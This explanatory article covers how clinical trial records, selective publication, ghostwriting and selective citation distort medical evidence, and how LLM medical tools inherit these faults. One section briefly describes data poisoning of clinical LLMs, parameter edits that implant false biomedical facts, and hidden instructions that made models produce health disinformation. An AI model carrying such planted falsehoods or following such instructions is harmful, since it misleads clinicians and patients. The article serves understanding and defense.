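# Corruption of the medical evidence that AI systems learn from and retrieve

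## What is the medical evidence base, and how do AI systems use it?

The medical evidence base is the record of research on what treatments do. It includes clinical trials and other studies, reviews that pool their results, guidelines that turn them into advice, and web pages and reference works that restate them for doctors and patients. Universities, drug companies, journals, governments and charities all add to this record, and each has some power over what goes in. In the past, some of them distorted it, for example by withholding trials with unfavorable results or by paying for articles that were published under other people's names.

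Many people who rely on this record now reach it through large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on large amounts of text to continue and respond to text. According to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, the monthly number of US clinicians using OpenEvidence, an AI tool that answers medical questions with citations, rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. If the record is skewed, the tool's answers may be skewed too. How much depends on where the fault is in the record and how the system obtained the text.

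### From trial to prescription

Dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, was the first drug proven to lower the death rate among patients hospitalized with COVID-19. Its history is a good guide to the evidence base, partly because little went wrong.

RECOVERY is a UK-led randomised controlled trial, which means it assigns patients to treatments by chance so that researchers can credit differences in outcome to the treatment. Before they have results, researchers are supposed to enter their plan in a trial registry, a public list of studies and their designs. The entry includes the primary outcome, the result they declare in advance as their main test. ISRCTN's *A randomised trial of treatments to prevent death* (2020) is RECOVERY's entry in one such registry. The team submitted it on 30 March 2020, and the registry listed it on 2 April as a prospective registration. Such an entry makes it harder to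 swap the main test for a more flattering one later, and it leaves a public record of the trial even if nobody publishes the results.

The team announced preliminary results on 16 June 2020. The RECOVERY Collaborative Group's journal article, *Dexamethasone in Hospitalized Patients with Covid-19*, then gave the full findings, the public funders and the registration numbers. The benefit depended heavily on how ill the patients were. Among those on a mechanical ventilator, 29.3% of the dexamethasone group died within 28 days, against 41.4% of the group on usual care. Among those on oxygen alone, the figures were 23.3% and 26.2%. Among patients who needed no help with breathing, a higher proportion died on the drug than without it, 17.8% against 14.0%, but that difference could be chance. The rate ratio (the death rate on the drug divided by the rate without it) was 1.19, and the data were compatible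 with anything from 0.92, a slight benefit, to 1.55, a serious harm. The trial therefore supports the claim that dexamethasone saves lives among patients who need breathing support and may hurt those who don't.

Next came a systematic review, which gathers and appraises all the research on a question by a stated method and often pools the results. Närhi, Moonesinghe and colleagues (2022) describe these events in *Implementation of corticosteroids in treatment of COVID-19*. On 2 September 2020, a pooled analysis of critically ill patients found that the odds of death were about a third lower with steroids than with standard care. The next day, the World Health Organization and NICE, the body that writes guidelines for the UK's health service, published guidelines on steroids. A guideline tells clinicians what to do for a given kind of patient, and its panel usually also rates how certain the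 evidence is, most often by a method called GRADE. Both guidelines recommended 6 mg of dexamethasone a day, for up to ten days, in severe or critical disease. UK clinical guidance had already changed on the day of the June announcement.

The claim then spread to web pages. The NHS's *UK-led clinical trial RECOVERY shows steroid dexamethasone reduces deaths* accurately reports in two sentences that deaths fell by a third in ventilated patients and by a fifth in those on oxygen only. It omits the patients who needed no oxygen, though, and gives the preliminary rate ratios, 0.65 and 0.80, rather than the journal article's 0.64 and 0.82. The difference is trivial, but it shows how a copy keeps the figures that were current when it was made.

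The last step from evidence to patient is the prescription. Närhi and colleagues audited 237 UK hospitals and found that the share of COVID-19 patients on oxygen who received steroids rose from 27.5% in the week before the trial result was announced to between 75% and 80% in January 2021. Patients over 80 had about half the odds of receiving steroids of those under 50, even after adjustment for how ill they were. Still, the trial result changed treatment at most bedsides in about seven months. A wrong result could have spread the same way, since guideline panels rely on reviews, reviewers rely on articles, and hardly anyone later in the process goes back to the patient data.

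### What a model takes from its training data

An LLM first gets medical content from training data, the text from which developers set its internal parameters before anyone uses the model. The model receives this text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each next token. A program compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual token more likely. After trillions of these steps, the model can answer questions about a drug such as dexamethasone. It does so using parameters that thousands of documents have each changed slightly, without consulting the documents themselves.

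Most of those documents are web pages. For *TheBlueScrubs-v1, a comprehensive curated medical dataset derived from the internet*, Felipe, Garcia and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to pick out the clearly medical text in an open training corpus of 627 billion tokens. They found about 25 billion tokens, or 4% of the corpus. By their count of sources, roughly 95% of this text came from two general web crawls and about a third of one percent from Wikipedia. They put all of PubMed, the main public database of biomedical papers, at around 10 billion tokens. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025), which collects what developers have disclosed about their training data, gives only one detailed breakdown, and it shows a similar mix: 2,479 billion tokens of web crawl, 89 billion from the forum site Reddit and 70 billion from an index of scholarly papers. Many developers disclose much less. Meta, for example,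 says little more about one of its corpora than that it is a new mix of public internet data.

Models built for medicine train on more scholarly text, but much of it may be abstracts rather than full papers. *Reviewing Clinical Knowledge in Medical Large Language Models* (2025) describes a widely used medical corpus of 48.1 billion tokens that combines 46,000 clinical guidelines, 5 million full papers and the abstracts of another 16.1 million papers whose full text is behind a paywall. For the paywalled papers, the model learns from the researchers' own summary without seeing the data tables. Some developers are moving back towards the open web. *MedLLM* (2026) describes selecting passages of general web text that resembled medical exam and research questions, because its developers judged PubMed too dominated by abstract-style prose. The selection score measures resemblance, so a confident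 falsehood written like a textbook would presumably score well.

Developers filter documents for quality, but checking whether they are true is hard at this scale. Felipe and colleagues had another LLM grade every document for medical relevance, factual precision and safety, and asked three clinicians to check a sample of 60. The clinicians rated only relevance and safety, because people could not judge factual precision consistently without reference material. The team warns that misinformation and outdated content may have survived the filters.

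Training also discards most of the information a careful reader would use to judge a source. People consider where they read something when deciding how much to trust it, whereas models "process all content as equivalent samples" (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025, *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*). Some signals remain in the text, such as a journal's name or a sentence about funding. But a registry entry, a press release and a supplement seller's blog are all processed the same way, with no field in the data to identify the type of source.

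Gao and colleagues restored part of the label by placing each document's web address before its text for the first 90% of training. A model with 1.6 billion parameters then matched the average test performance of an ordinary one while using 33% less data. The model also learned some association between address and content. It scored 60.9% on a test of common-sense questions when a trivia site's address preceded the question, and 53.6% when the address belonged to an anonymous message board. But invented addresses also helped, and experiments with scrambled ones led the team to conclude that the labels mainly serve to group documents by source. Grouping documents this way doesn't establish which sources are trustworthy, and none of these tests was about medicine.

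### What retrieval changes

Retrieval, also called retrieval-augmented generation, gives a model documents to answer from when someone asks a question. An operator first assembles a corpus, the collection to be searched. The software ranks the documents by how well they match the question and passes the top few to the model, which writes an answer with references. The corpus can be broad or narrow. *Med-R²* (2025), an academic system, searches research papers, about 470,000 encyclopedia entries, textbook material and about 10,000 guideline documents. Other corpora depend on licences. Fierce Healthcare's *JAMA signs multi-year deal with OpenEvidence to inform AI-powered medical search engine* describes one that covers the full text of 13 journals.

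Retrieval is easier to inspect and correct than training. The reader can see which documents the system used, and an operator who finds a bad one can delete it, while a developer has no comparably simple way to remove one article from a trained model. But each retrieved document has much more influence on the answer than a single article has among the millions used in training. The answer may depend on only a handful of documents, so anyone who can affect the ranking can affect the answer. The model also still uses what it learned in training, which can fill gaps between the retrieved passages without a citation.

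Citations also help only the people who open them. Most of the doctors NBC News interviewed about OpenEvidence said they open them only when a result is unexpected, according to Gizmodo's *Your Doctor Is Most Likely Consulting This Free AI Chatbot, Report Says*. That makes sense for a busy clinician, but it means that an error that fits what the doctor already believes will probably go unchecked.

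### Four ways to corrupt the record

Fabrication puts a false document into the record: a trial nobody ran, or a guideline no panel wrote.

Distortion misdescribes a real study, and omitting a few words can be enough. A sound trial found that dexamethasone cut COVID-19 deaths by a third in ventilated patients. Dropping "in ventilated patients" leaves the claim that "dexamethasone cuts COVID-19 deaths by a third", and a doctor who acted on it would give the drug to people breathing unaided. In that group, 17.8% died with the drug and 14.0% without it.

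Omission means that a real study is missing from the evidence, usually because nobody published it. A retrieval system can also omit a published trial by ranking it below the cut-off for the results it returns.

Promotion uses payment or effort to make a source more prominent, so that people and machines come across it more often and other sources less often. The promoted source may be perfectly accurate.

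Fact-checking works well against fabrication because a false document makes a claim that someone can look up, such as that an article or registry entry exists. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, checked all 4,979 references that OpenEvidence returned in response to 150 test questions. They confirmed none as fabricated and found attribution errors in three abstracts. They did not examine whether the references supported the statements attached to them, the check that would expose distortion. That check is slower because someone has to read each source against each claim, but both texts are available to compare.

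Omitted evidence is hard to detect because a checker has nothing to compare. If two of five trials favour a drug, three find no effect, and only the favourable two are published, a model could summarise both papers accurately, with real references, and still reach the wrong conclusion. To catch this, a checker needs to know which trials were run. The nearest thing to such a list is the trial registry, where anyone who looks can see that a trial has an entry but no results. Fluent answers make readers less likely to look. A page of search results at least shows competing links, whereas in a chatbot's single reply "the alternatives that lost out simply never appear" (Wójcik, Domienik-Karłowicz and Rulkiewicz, 2026, *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots*).

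A specialist might notice the gap from memory, but the person asking is often not a specialist in the subject. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) reports that between 35% and 88% of questions fell outside the clinician's own field, depending on the specialty. That range comes from the same study as Harvard's usage figure, and three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence.

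### Attack, commercial influence and ordinary error

The same fault can have very different causes, and the cause matters for who could have prevented it.

A deliberate attack aims to make a system give wrong answers. The best-known form is data poisoning, in which someone places text in a corpus to change what a model says. The motive might be sabotage, fraud, politics or mischief. Attackers can easily reach the training data because developers use public web content, and *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* gives this as the reason such models are exposed. Other attacks require access to the system itself. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reports that directly altering 1.1% of a model's parameters made it repeat false biomedical facts, while it still performed well on other biomedical tasks. An outsider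 with only a website can fabricate, distort and promote evidence, but would find it harder to omit evidence because they can't remove other people's trials from journals.

Commercial influence aims to increase sales, and the people behind it may believe everything they publish. A drug company that sponsors a trial often controls the data, so it can leave out results in a way that an outsider can't. It can also pay for writing that presents a result favorably and for advertising that brings the result to doctors' attention. It therefore has less need to fabricate data, which is the one method that a simple check tends to expose. Commercial influence was less of a concern with the RECOVERY trial because it was publicly funded and the drug was already cheap.

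AI companies have commercial interests, and they control source selection, ranking and the hidden instructions given to a model. Wójcik and colleagues cite an experiment in which such instructions made general-purpose models produce health disinformation in 88 of 100 tested responses. They caution that "configurability is not steering", and they found no study in their literature search establishing that a deployed health assistant favours its owner's products. One comparison found LLM answers less commercially biased than ordinary web search.

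Anyone who handles medical evidence can introduce errors without meaning to. Researchers miscalculate, web editors lose details when they shorten text, and guidance goes out of date. Närhi and colleagues recount that NICE's advice of September 2020 reserved steroids for severe or critical COVID-19, and that in April 2021 NICE extended them to every patient who needed oxygen. A page that correctly copied the first version became wrong seven months later, and a crawler would collect both versions without distinguishing them.

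Readers often can't tell from the text alone which of these causes is at work. A trial that a company suppressed leaves the same gap in the journals as one that a tired investigator never wrote up. Telling them apart requires evidence from outside the published record, such as registry entries, regulators' files or a company's internal letters.

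## How did unpublished and selectively reported trials mislead doctors?

For antidepressants, the evidence from outside the published record came from the files of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator. A company seeking approval for a drug must register with the FDA every trial it plans to use in its application, and must state the primary outcome beforehand. It later submits the results and raw data, and FDA statisticians run their own analyses. The company decides separately what to send to journals. Anyone can therefore compare the FDA's reviews with the published accounts of the same trials.

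### Antidepressants in two records

In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) compared FDA reviews with journal publications for 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004. The FDA's reviews covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. The FDA judged 38 (51%) positive, meaning the drug beat placebo on the primary outcome. A doctor reading the journals would have found 51 of the trials, and 48 of those (94%) looked positive.

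| FDA's judgment | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 5 | 3 | 16 |

The questionable group includes trials that missed their primary outcome but had significant results on several secondary ones.

Most of the trials with unfavorable results were never published. In another 11, the drug failed to beat placebo on the primary outcome, but the published article presented a different, positive result as if it were the main one. Nine of these articles omitted the primary result, and two gave it less prominence than the positive findings.

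Turner and colleagues also calculated effect sizes, which measure how much better a treatment did than its comparator. They divided the difference between the average results on drug and placebo by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely patients' results vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The effect size was 0.31 across all the trials in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, about a third higher. For individual drugs, the inflation ranged from 11% to 69%. Counting only the published trials but using the FDA's numbers for them gives an effect size of 0.37. So roughly 0.06 of the inflation came from missing trials, and the other 0.04 from the way authors reported the rest.

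All 12 drugs still beat placebo when the missing trials were included, so the journals misled doctors about how well the drugs worked, not whether they worked. The team couldn't tell whether companies had held papers back or editors had rejected them. It also excluded articles that covered several trials, so it probably counted a few published trials as unpublished. It's reasonable to infer that the extra 0.10 changed doctors' choices, but the team didn't measure prescribing.

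### How accurate papers add up to a wrong answer

*Prying Open the File Drawer* (Sparks, 2009) recounts that the psychologist Robert Rosenthal, one of Turner's coauthors, named the "file drawer problem" in 1979. Rosenthal's worst case was a literature made up entirely of the 5% of studies that find an effect by chance, but far milder filtering is enough to mislead.

Suppose that ten trials of equal size test the same drug. Five find an effect of 0.40 and five find 0.10, so the average is 0.25. Now suppose that four of the weak trials stay in the drawer. Readers have five results of 0.40 and one of 0.10:

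(5 × 0.40 + 1 × 0.10) ÷ 6 = 0.35

That is 40% too high, even though every published paper is accurate. The one weak trial makes the set look more trustworthy, because it suggests that nobody was hiding bad results. Pooling the six in a systematic review makes the estimate more precise but leaves it too high. Statisticians have devised tests for missing trials, but Turner and colleagues knew of none that could reliably detect the bias or rule it out.

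### Paroxetine: Study 329

Between 1994 and 1998 SmithKline Beecham, now GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), tested its antidepressant paroxetine, sold as Paxil or Seroxat, in 275 adolescents with major depression. The trial, Study 329, compared paroxetine with placebo and with imipramine, an older antidepressant. In 2001 the *Journal of the American Academy of Child & Adolescent Psychiatry* published the results in an article concluding that paroxetine was safe and effective for 12- to 18-year-olds.

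*Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) reanalysed the trial according to the company's own protocol. The two primary outcomes were the change in score on a standard depression scale over eight weeks and the share of patients who responded to treatment. Scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo. This 1.6-point difference could easily be due to chance, and it was smaller than the 4 points the protocol had treated as clinically meaningful. Neither drug beat placebo on any outcome specified in the protocol. The significant results in the 2001 article came from four outcomes that weren't in the protocol. According to the company's internal report, those outcomes belonged to an analysis plan written about two months before researchers learned which treatment each patient had received. Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GSK for that plan but never found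 evidence of it.

A company that picks its outcomes after seeing the data has a good chance of finding something to report, even if the drug does nothing. The internal report compared the groups on 28 variables. If the drug had no effect and the 28 outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one would cross the usual 5% threshold would be 1 − 0.95²⁸, or about 76%. Measures of depression tend to move together, so the real chance was lower.

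The harms were more serious. Le Noury and colleagues found more suicidal thinking and behaviour among patients on paroxetine. Labels had hidden some of this. *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD) within the Context of the Trial Reporting System* gives the example of "mood lability", a term used for events that the reanalysis counted as suicidality. The team checked only 34% of participants' original case forms, and some of its members had already publicly criticised the 2001 article. It acknowledged the possible bias and shared its data with others.

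Lawsuits did much to expose this. In 2004 New York's attorney general sued GSK, alleging that it had suppressed and misreported its trials of paroxetine in children. In 2012 the company agreed to pay $3 billion to settle civil and criminal charges, some of which concerned the promotion of paroxetine for adolescents and the journal article. When researchers asked GSK in 2013 whether it would correct the record, it replied that the article "accurately reflects the honestly-held views of the clinical investigator authors". After negotiation, it gave the reanalysis team access to about 77,000 pages of case forms on a restricted website.

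Regulators acted long before the journal did. *The rules of retraction* (Newman, 2010) describes two academics trying to have the article withdrawn years after regulators had barred paroxetine for under-18s. The article had 451 citations by the time the journal issued its first notice about it, on 30 September 2025, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). The notice was an expression of concern, which warns readers without withdrawing the paper, and the journal didn't specify the concerns. It issued the notice three weeks after a lawyer sued the journal's owner and its publisher. A judge dismissed the suit on 24 March 2026 (Retraction Watch, *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’*). The journal has not retracted the article or announced the outcome of its review.

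### Gabapentin: changing the main test

Gabapentin, sold as Neurontin, won FDA approval in 1993 as an add-on treatment for epilepsy. US doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other conditions, which is called off-label use, but the manufacturer generally may not market it for them. Journal articles offered a way around this restriction. Vedula, Goldman and colleagues (2012), in *Implementation of a publication strategy in the context of reporting biases*, reviewed more than 20,000 pages of internal documents from Parke-Davis, which made the drug, and Pfizer, which later acquired Parke-Davis. For each new use, the company had weighed an "indication strategy" of running trials to win approval against a "publication strategy" of running trials and spreading the findings through the medical literature. For migraine, a marketing assessment from July 1996 recommended the publication strategy,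 partly because the patent would expire around the time the company could apply for approval. The results were to be published "if positive".

The company sponsored 21 trials in migraine, bipolar disorder and two types of pain. Eight never appeared in a journal, including all six on nociceptive pain, which comes from injured tissue. In an earlier analysis, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2009, Vedula and colleagues compared the published trials with their protocols. According to NEJM Clinician, the primary outcomes, or main tests, in eight of 12 published reports differed from those the researchers had set in advance. The Pharma Letter's *Pfizer disputes NEJM findings of skewing data on Neurontin* reports that the articles omitted six of the protocols' 21 primary outcomes and presented four others as secondary outcomes. The articles listed 28 primary outcomes, 12 of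 them new.

Negative results could also appear in pooled analyses that reported a benefit. The company had an internal report on one unsuccessful trial in nerve pain by February 2000. Two journals rejected the manuscript, and their reviewers raised concerns about its methods and company bias. In January 2003, a review article pooled the trial's data with four other company trials and claimed an overall benefit. A medical writing firm had drafted the article without acknowledgment.

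In a statement quoted in ABC News' *Trial Data on Anti-Seizure Drug Might Have Been Manipulated*, Pfizer called the suggestion that it had tried to mislead doctors "untrue" and pointed out that the 2009 analysis grew out of a report written for litigation. The senior author had indeed prepared that report for the plaintiffs' lawyers. Gordh, Jensen and Kalso (2010), in *Reporting of Trials of Gabapentin*, strongly disputed how the analysis had classified their own trial. These objections call for caution about individual trials and about motive. They matter less for the eight unpublished trials, since deciding whether a trial was published takes little judgment.

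Pfizer paid $430 million in criminal fines and civil penalties in 2004. Therapeutics Initiative's *Gabapentin for pain* (2009) reports that gabapentin use in British Columbia was still rising five years later and cost more than $30 million a year, 63% of it public money. Some of that use was sound, because gabapentin does help with certain nerve pain and the FDA had approved it in 2002 for pain after shingles. But the literature made it hard for doctors to tell which uses were supported by good evidence.

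### Oseltamivir: reading the full reports

Governments stockpiled the flu drug oseltamivir, which Roche sells as Tamiflu, in case of a pandemic. Britain alone spent £424 million on it. The case for stockpiling rested largely on the claim that the drug would prevent complications such as pneumonia and keep people out of hospital. That claim relied on a 2003 article by Kaiser and colleagues that pooled ten company trials. Only two of those trials had been published in full in journals.

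Cochrane, an international network that produces systematic reviews, had repeated the claim. In 2009 the Japanese paediatrician Keiji Hayashi pointed out that its reviewers had never seen the other eight trials. The reviewers asked Roche for the data, and a public campaign followed. In 2013 Roche handed over its clinical study reports, which are the detailed accounts companies write for regulators. A report on a single trial can run to thousands of pages.

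Jefferson and colleagues then set the journal articles aside and worked from these reports. Their 2014 Cochrane review, *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in adults and children*, covered 20 trials of oseltamivir. In adults, the drug shortened symptoms by about 17 hours, from 7 days to 6.3. The reviewers found no reduction in hospital admissions. Fewer patients on the drug reported pneumonia, but there was no such effect in trials that used a detailed form to diagnose pneumonia. For every 22 adults treated, about one extra person vomited.

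Not everyone accepted this. In 2015 Dobson and colleagues, using trial data and funding from Roche, found fewer hospital admissions among patients with confirmed flu who took oseltamivir. Hanula and colleagues pooled 15 trials in 2023 and found no such reduction. Both sides can now examine the data they disagree about. In 2014 the European Medicines Agency adopted a policy of publishing clinical study reports for newly approved drugs. In 2017 the World Health Organization moved oseltamivir from the core part of its essential medicines list to the complementary part.

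### Does company money predict the result?

The paroxetine, gabapentin and oseltamivir cases are famous because something went wrong, so they can't show how common the problem is. A 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, covered 75 papers that had compared drug and device studies by source of funding. Company-sponsored studies reported favorable efficacy results 1.27 times as often as other studies, and favorable conclusions 1.34 times as often.

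At least part of this has innocent explanations. Large trials are expensive, so a company will usually drop a drug that looks weak before paying for one, whereas a university team may be testing a drug that is unlikely to work. Company trials may also be larger, and so more likely to detect a real effect. Lundh and colleagues found company trials about as well designed as other studies on most counts, and better at keeping patients and researchers unaware of who received which treatment.

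Conclusions matched the results less often in company-sponsored studies than in other studies. A company can also bias a well-run trial in its favor by comparing its product with a weak alternative. Selective publication would also make the published results favor the sponsor, even if the trials themselves had no faults. Sponsorship is therefore a good reason to look for a study's protocol and any missing trials, but not enough reason to discard the study.

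### Have registration laws fixed it?

A registry can expose missing trials only if sponsors use it. The US registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, but sponsors were slow to register their trials. In 2004 a group of leading medical editors announced that their journals would publish only trials registered in advance, and registrations rose by 73% over five months of the following year. A 2007 US law made registration compulsory for many trials and required their sponsors to post results, normally within a year of finishing the main data collection.

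Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the 2008 comparison on four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013 to see whether reporting had improved. The FDA had reviewed 30 trials with 13,747 patients and again judged half of them positive. All 15 positive trials were published as positive. Of the other 15, seven (47%) were published with their disappointing results clearly reported, compared with 11% for the older drugs. (The 2008 article's own count, 3 of 36, is nearer 8%.) Six were not published. The last two were published only in a single combined article, where a different way of handling dropouts produced a significant positive result from two failed trials. The article did not give their separate results until the fifth page of its results section.

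The effect size was 0.29 in the journals and 0.24 in the FDA's data, so the inflation had halved from 0.10 to 0.05. When the team counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved, the inflation disappeared. In the follow-up's list of trials, all 22 with a registry number reached a journal in some form, while six of the eight without one did not. This fits the idea that registration works, but four drugs are a small sample, and Turner and colleagues say lawsuits and bad publicity might have produced much of the change anyway. They didn't examine harms, which were the worst part of Study 329.

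Compliance with the reporting rule has been poor. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, writing in the *Lancet* in 2020, followed 4,209 trials that were due to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov by September 2019. Sponsors met the one-year deadline for 41% of these trials and had posted results, on time or late, for 64%. Companies did better than universities. The gap was wider in Europe, where Goldacre and colleagues found in 2018 that commercial sponsors had posted results for 68% of the trials that were due, and non-commercial sponsors for 11%. Much of the missing evidence therefore comes from trials whose sponsors had no product to sell. US law allows daily fines for late results, but more than $5 billion in potential fines had gone uncollected by the time of a 2022 follow-up.

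Posting results doesn't stop an author from recasting them, either. In November 2026 the physician Kennedy reported in *The FDA considered the key Auvelity trial negative* that a trial of a recent antidepressant had appeared in the *American Journal of Psychiatry* as a clear success, although the FDA had judged it negative. This is one physician's reading of the documents, but the journal has published Kennedy's letter about it. A stronger remedy would be for journals to accept or reject a trial on its design, before it has any results. More than 300 journals in various fields offer this option, called Registered Reports, but Turner and colleagues note that the major medical journals have been slow to adopt it.

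The older literature is a separate problem because later rules didn't correct it. The FDA approved every drug in the 2008 comparison before the US reporting law existed, and doctors still prescribe many of them. Reviewers are still dealing with the old articles. In *Comparative efficacy of antidepressants for acute adolescent major depressive disorder*, Gong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) set out to test how much historical trials with serious data problems affect current estimates of how well antidepressants work in teenagers.

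## How did ghostwriting and drug marketing reach doctors?

The article on Study 329 listed academic researchers as its authors, but a professional writer at Scientific Therapeutics Information produced every draft. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* (McHenry, 2010) reports that she worked from a summary of the drug company's report, with limited input from the named authors. They thanked her in the small print for "editorial assistance". This is ghostwriting, in which someone with a concealed role, often paid by a company, writes what appears under other people's names.

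Ghostwriting and other marketing change how doctors interpret the evidence, even when every trial has been published. Marketing reached doctors through journal articles in one well-documented case, citations of an old letter in another, and patient-record software in a third. In all three, there is much better evidence of what companies did than of how many prescriptions followed.

### Hormone therapy: manuscripts first, authors later

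The FDA approved Premarin, Wyeth's oestrogen pill, for hot flushes in 1942. By the early 1970s, doctors were prescribing oestrogen to millions of women who had no symptoms. Sales fell in 1975, when researchers linked oestrogen to cancer of the womb lining. Hormones became popular again in the 1980s, after doctors added a second hormone, a progestin, to counter that risk. Wyeth's Prempro, approved in 1995, combined the two hormones.

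Randomised trials did not confirm supporters' claims that hormone therapy prevented heart disease, Alzheimer's disease and much else. A 1998 trial in women with heart disease found no protection against further heart trouble. In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, a large trial in healthy women, found that those on hormones had more breast cancers and strokes, fewer fractures, and no protection against heart disease.

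More than 14,000 plaintiffs sued Wyeth over breast cancer. Their lawyers obtained the company's correspondence with DesignWrite, a firm that wrote medical articles for drug companies. In July 2009 a federal judge made about 1,500 documents public, after the *New York Times* and the journal *PLoS Medicine* intervened in the case. In *The Haunting of Medical Journals*, Fugh-Berman (2010) used the documents to reconstruct how the articles were produced. She had been a paid expert witness in the litigation but was not paid for the analysis.

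DesignWrite wrote a first draft, revised it to meet Wyeth's comments, and only then sent the approved version to the academic who would appear as its author. Any changes the academic wanted went into a third draft. DesignWrite then helped to submit the paper and answered the journal's reviewers. Sometimes a manuscript was ready before it had an author. *Ghostwriting* (2009), by the *PLoS Medicine* editors, quotes a November 2003 email in which a writer thanks everyone for approving a set of manuscripts and says of one, "I have received no word on authors".

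The firm charged $25,000 for each of four trial reports and $20,000, later $25,000, for each review article. It counted more than 50 peer-reviewed publications on Wyeth's oestrogen products between 1997 and 2003. Fugh-Berman found no evidence that the academics were paid for signing, but a publication is valuable to an academic even without payment.

Review articles were especially useful. As with gabapentin, they could promote unapproved uses, such as preventing dementia or wrinkles, because the FDA doesn't treat journal articles as promotion. A review also needs no new data. One planning document advised the team to "identify data gaps" and fill them with review papers. Wyeth and DesignWrite settled in advance what readers should conclude, and Fugh-Berman matched their plans to the printed text:

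| Planned message | What the article told doctors |
|---|---|
| Question whether progestins cause breast cancer (2000) | Laboratory research gives no physiological basis for blaming progestin (2003) |
| Studies of hormones and breast cancer are inconsistent and don't prove cause | Recent studies "continue the pattern of inconsistency" (2001) |
| Future drugs in raloxifene's class may be better | Improved drugs in that class are "eagerly anticipated" (2001) |
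| The risks belong to all hormone products (2003) | The Women's Health Initiative's findings apply to all hormone products (2004) |

The original plan was to raise doubts about raloxifene, a rival osteoporosis drug, and a 1999 article questioned the risks and benefits of its whole class. The criticism then softened because Wyeth was developing its own drug in the same class, a reason unrelated to the evidence about raloxifene.

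The breast cancer messages spread furthest through a 2001 journal supplement, a separately bound issue that a company pays for. Wyeth spent $413,140.60 on a meeting of experts, the resulting supplement, and accreditation that let doctors earn education credit for reading it. The journal's mailing reached 128,000 physicians. The correct answer to one question in the test at the back was probably that hormone therapy is associated with fewer deaths from all causes. The supplement acknowledged an "unrestricted educational grant" from Wyeth but didn't mention DesignWrite.

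Some academics objected. Sandra Leiblum, who co-signed a review on hormones and sexuality, complained that the draft had many factual errors and overstated the role of hormones. She agreed to be an author only after DesignWrite made her changes. Another author tried and failed to get the ghostwriter credited. But Fugh-Berman found that DesignWrite and Wyeth generally accepted revisions only if they kept the marketing message intact. The review Leiblum co-signed still linked the loss of oestrogen to lower self-esteem and less sexual desire, which fitted Wyeth's publication plan for that period.

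The documents therefore prove that Wyeth planned the messages, paid for the drafts and concealed the writers, but they don't show how many women took hormones as a result. Fugh-Berman judges that the articles "almost certainly contributed" to widespread use. That seems likely, since a company would be unlikely to keep paying for reviews it thought had no effect. But the articles can't have created the demand, because millions of women were taking oestrogen decades before DesignWrite's first draft, and observational studies had given doctors a legitimate reason to expect a benefit for the heart. The articles more plausibly slowed the decline in demand when the trials contradicted those studies.

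Nobody knows how common ghostwriting is, because successful ghostwriting leaves little trace. *Challenging Medical Ghostwriting in US Courts* (Bosch, Esfandiari and McHenry, 2012) cites a study of 630 articles in six leading medical journals. In 2008, 21.0% had a ghost author, an honorary author who hadn't earned the credit, or both, down from 29.1% in 1996. Of the two, only ghost authorship had become less common.

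A ghostwritten article can also help promote a drug long after publication. Companies cite such articles in promotional material, and other researchers cite them in journals, both treating them as independent support for the drug. McHenry calls this "the circle of evidence", because a reader who follows the references from one piece of marketing arrives at another.

### Opioids: five sentences and 608 citations

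A company can also promote its message without a ghostwriter by using a genuine publication. On 10 January 1980, the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed a five-sentence letter from Jane Porter and Hershel Jick of Boston University, titled "Addiction Rare in Patients Treated with Narcotics". They had reviewed their files on 39,946 hospital patients, of whom 11,882 had received at least one narcotic. Among patients with no history of addiction, they found four reasonably well documented cases of addiction, or about one for every 3,000 people treated.

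Porter and Jick didn't report doses or how long treatment lasted, and they didn't follow patients after discharge. Their figures can't show what happens to people who take opioids at home for months for back pain, and Porter and Jick didn't claim they could. Their conclusion referred to the use of narcotics in hospitals.

Leung, Macdonald and colleagues (2017), in *A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction*, traced how later authors cited Porter and Jick's letter. They found 608 citations up to March 2017, compared with a median of 11 for eleven other letters from the same weeks. Two reviewers independently classified how each citation portrayed the letter. In 439 citations (72.2%), authors used it as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids, and in 491 (80.8%), they didn't mention that the letter's patients had been in hospital. Citations rose considerably after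 1995, when the opioid OxyContin came onto the market.

Most of the misuse came from authors leaving out the words that limited the letter's claim to certain patients, an omission that would also turn the dexamethasone result into bad advice. A few went much further, including one quoted by CBS News who wrote that pain patients with no history of abuse were "literally at no risk for addiction". Some of these authors may never have seen the letter. Its title made a much broader claim than the data supported, and until the journal put its full archive online in 2010, anyone who wanted to check had to find the printed issue.

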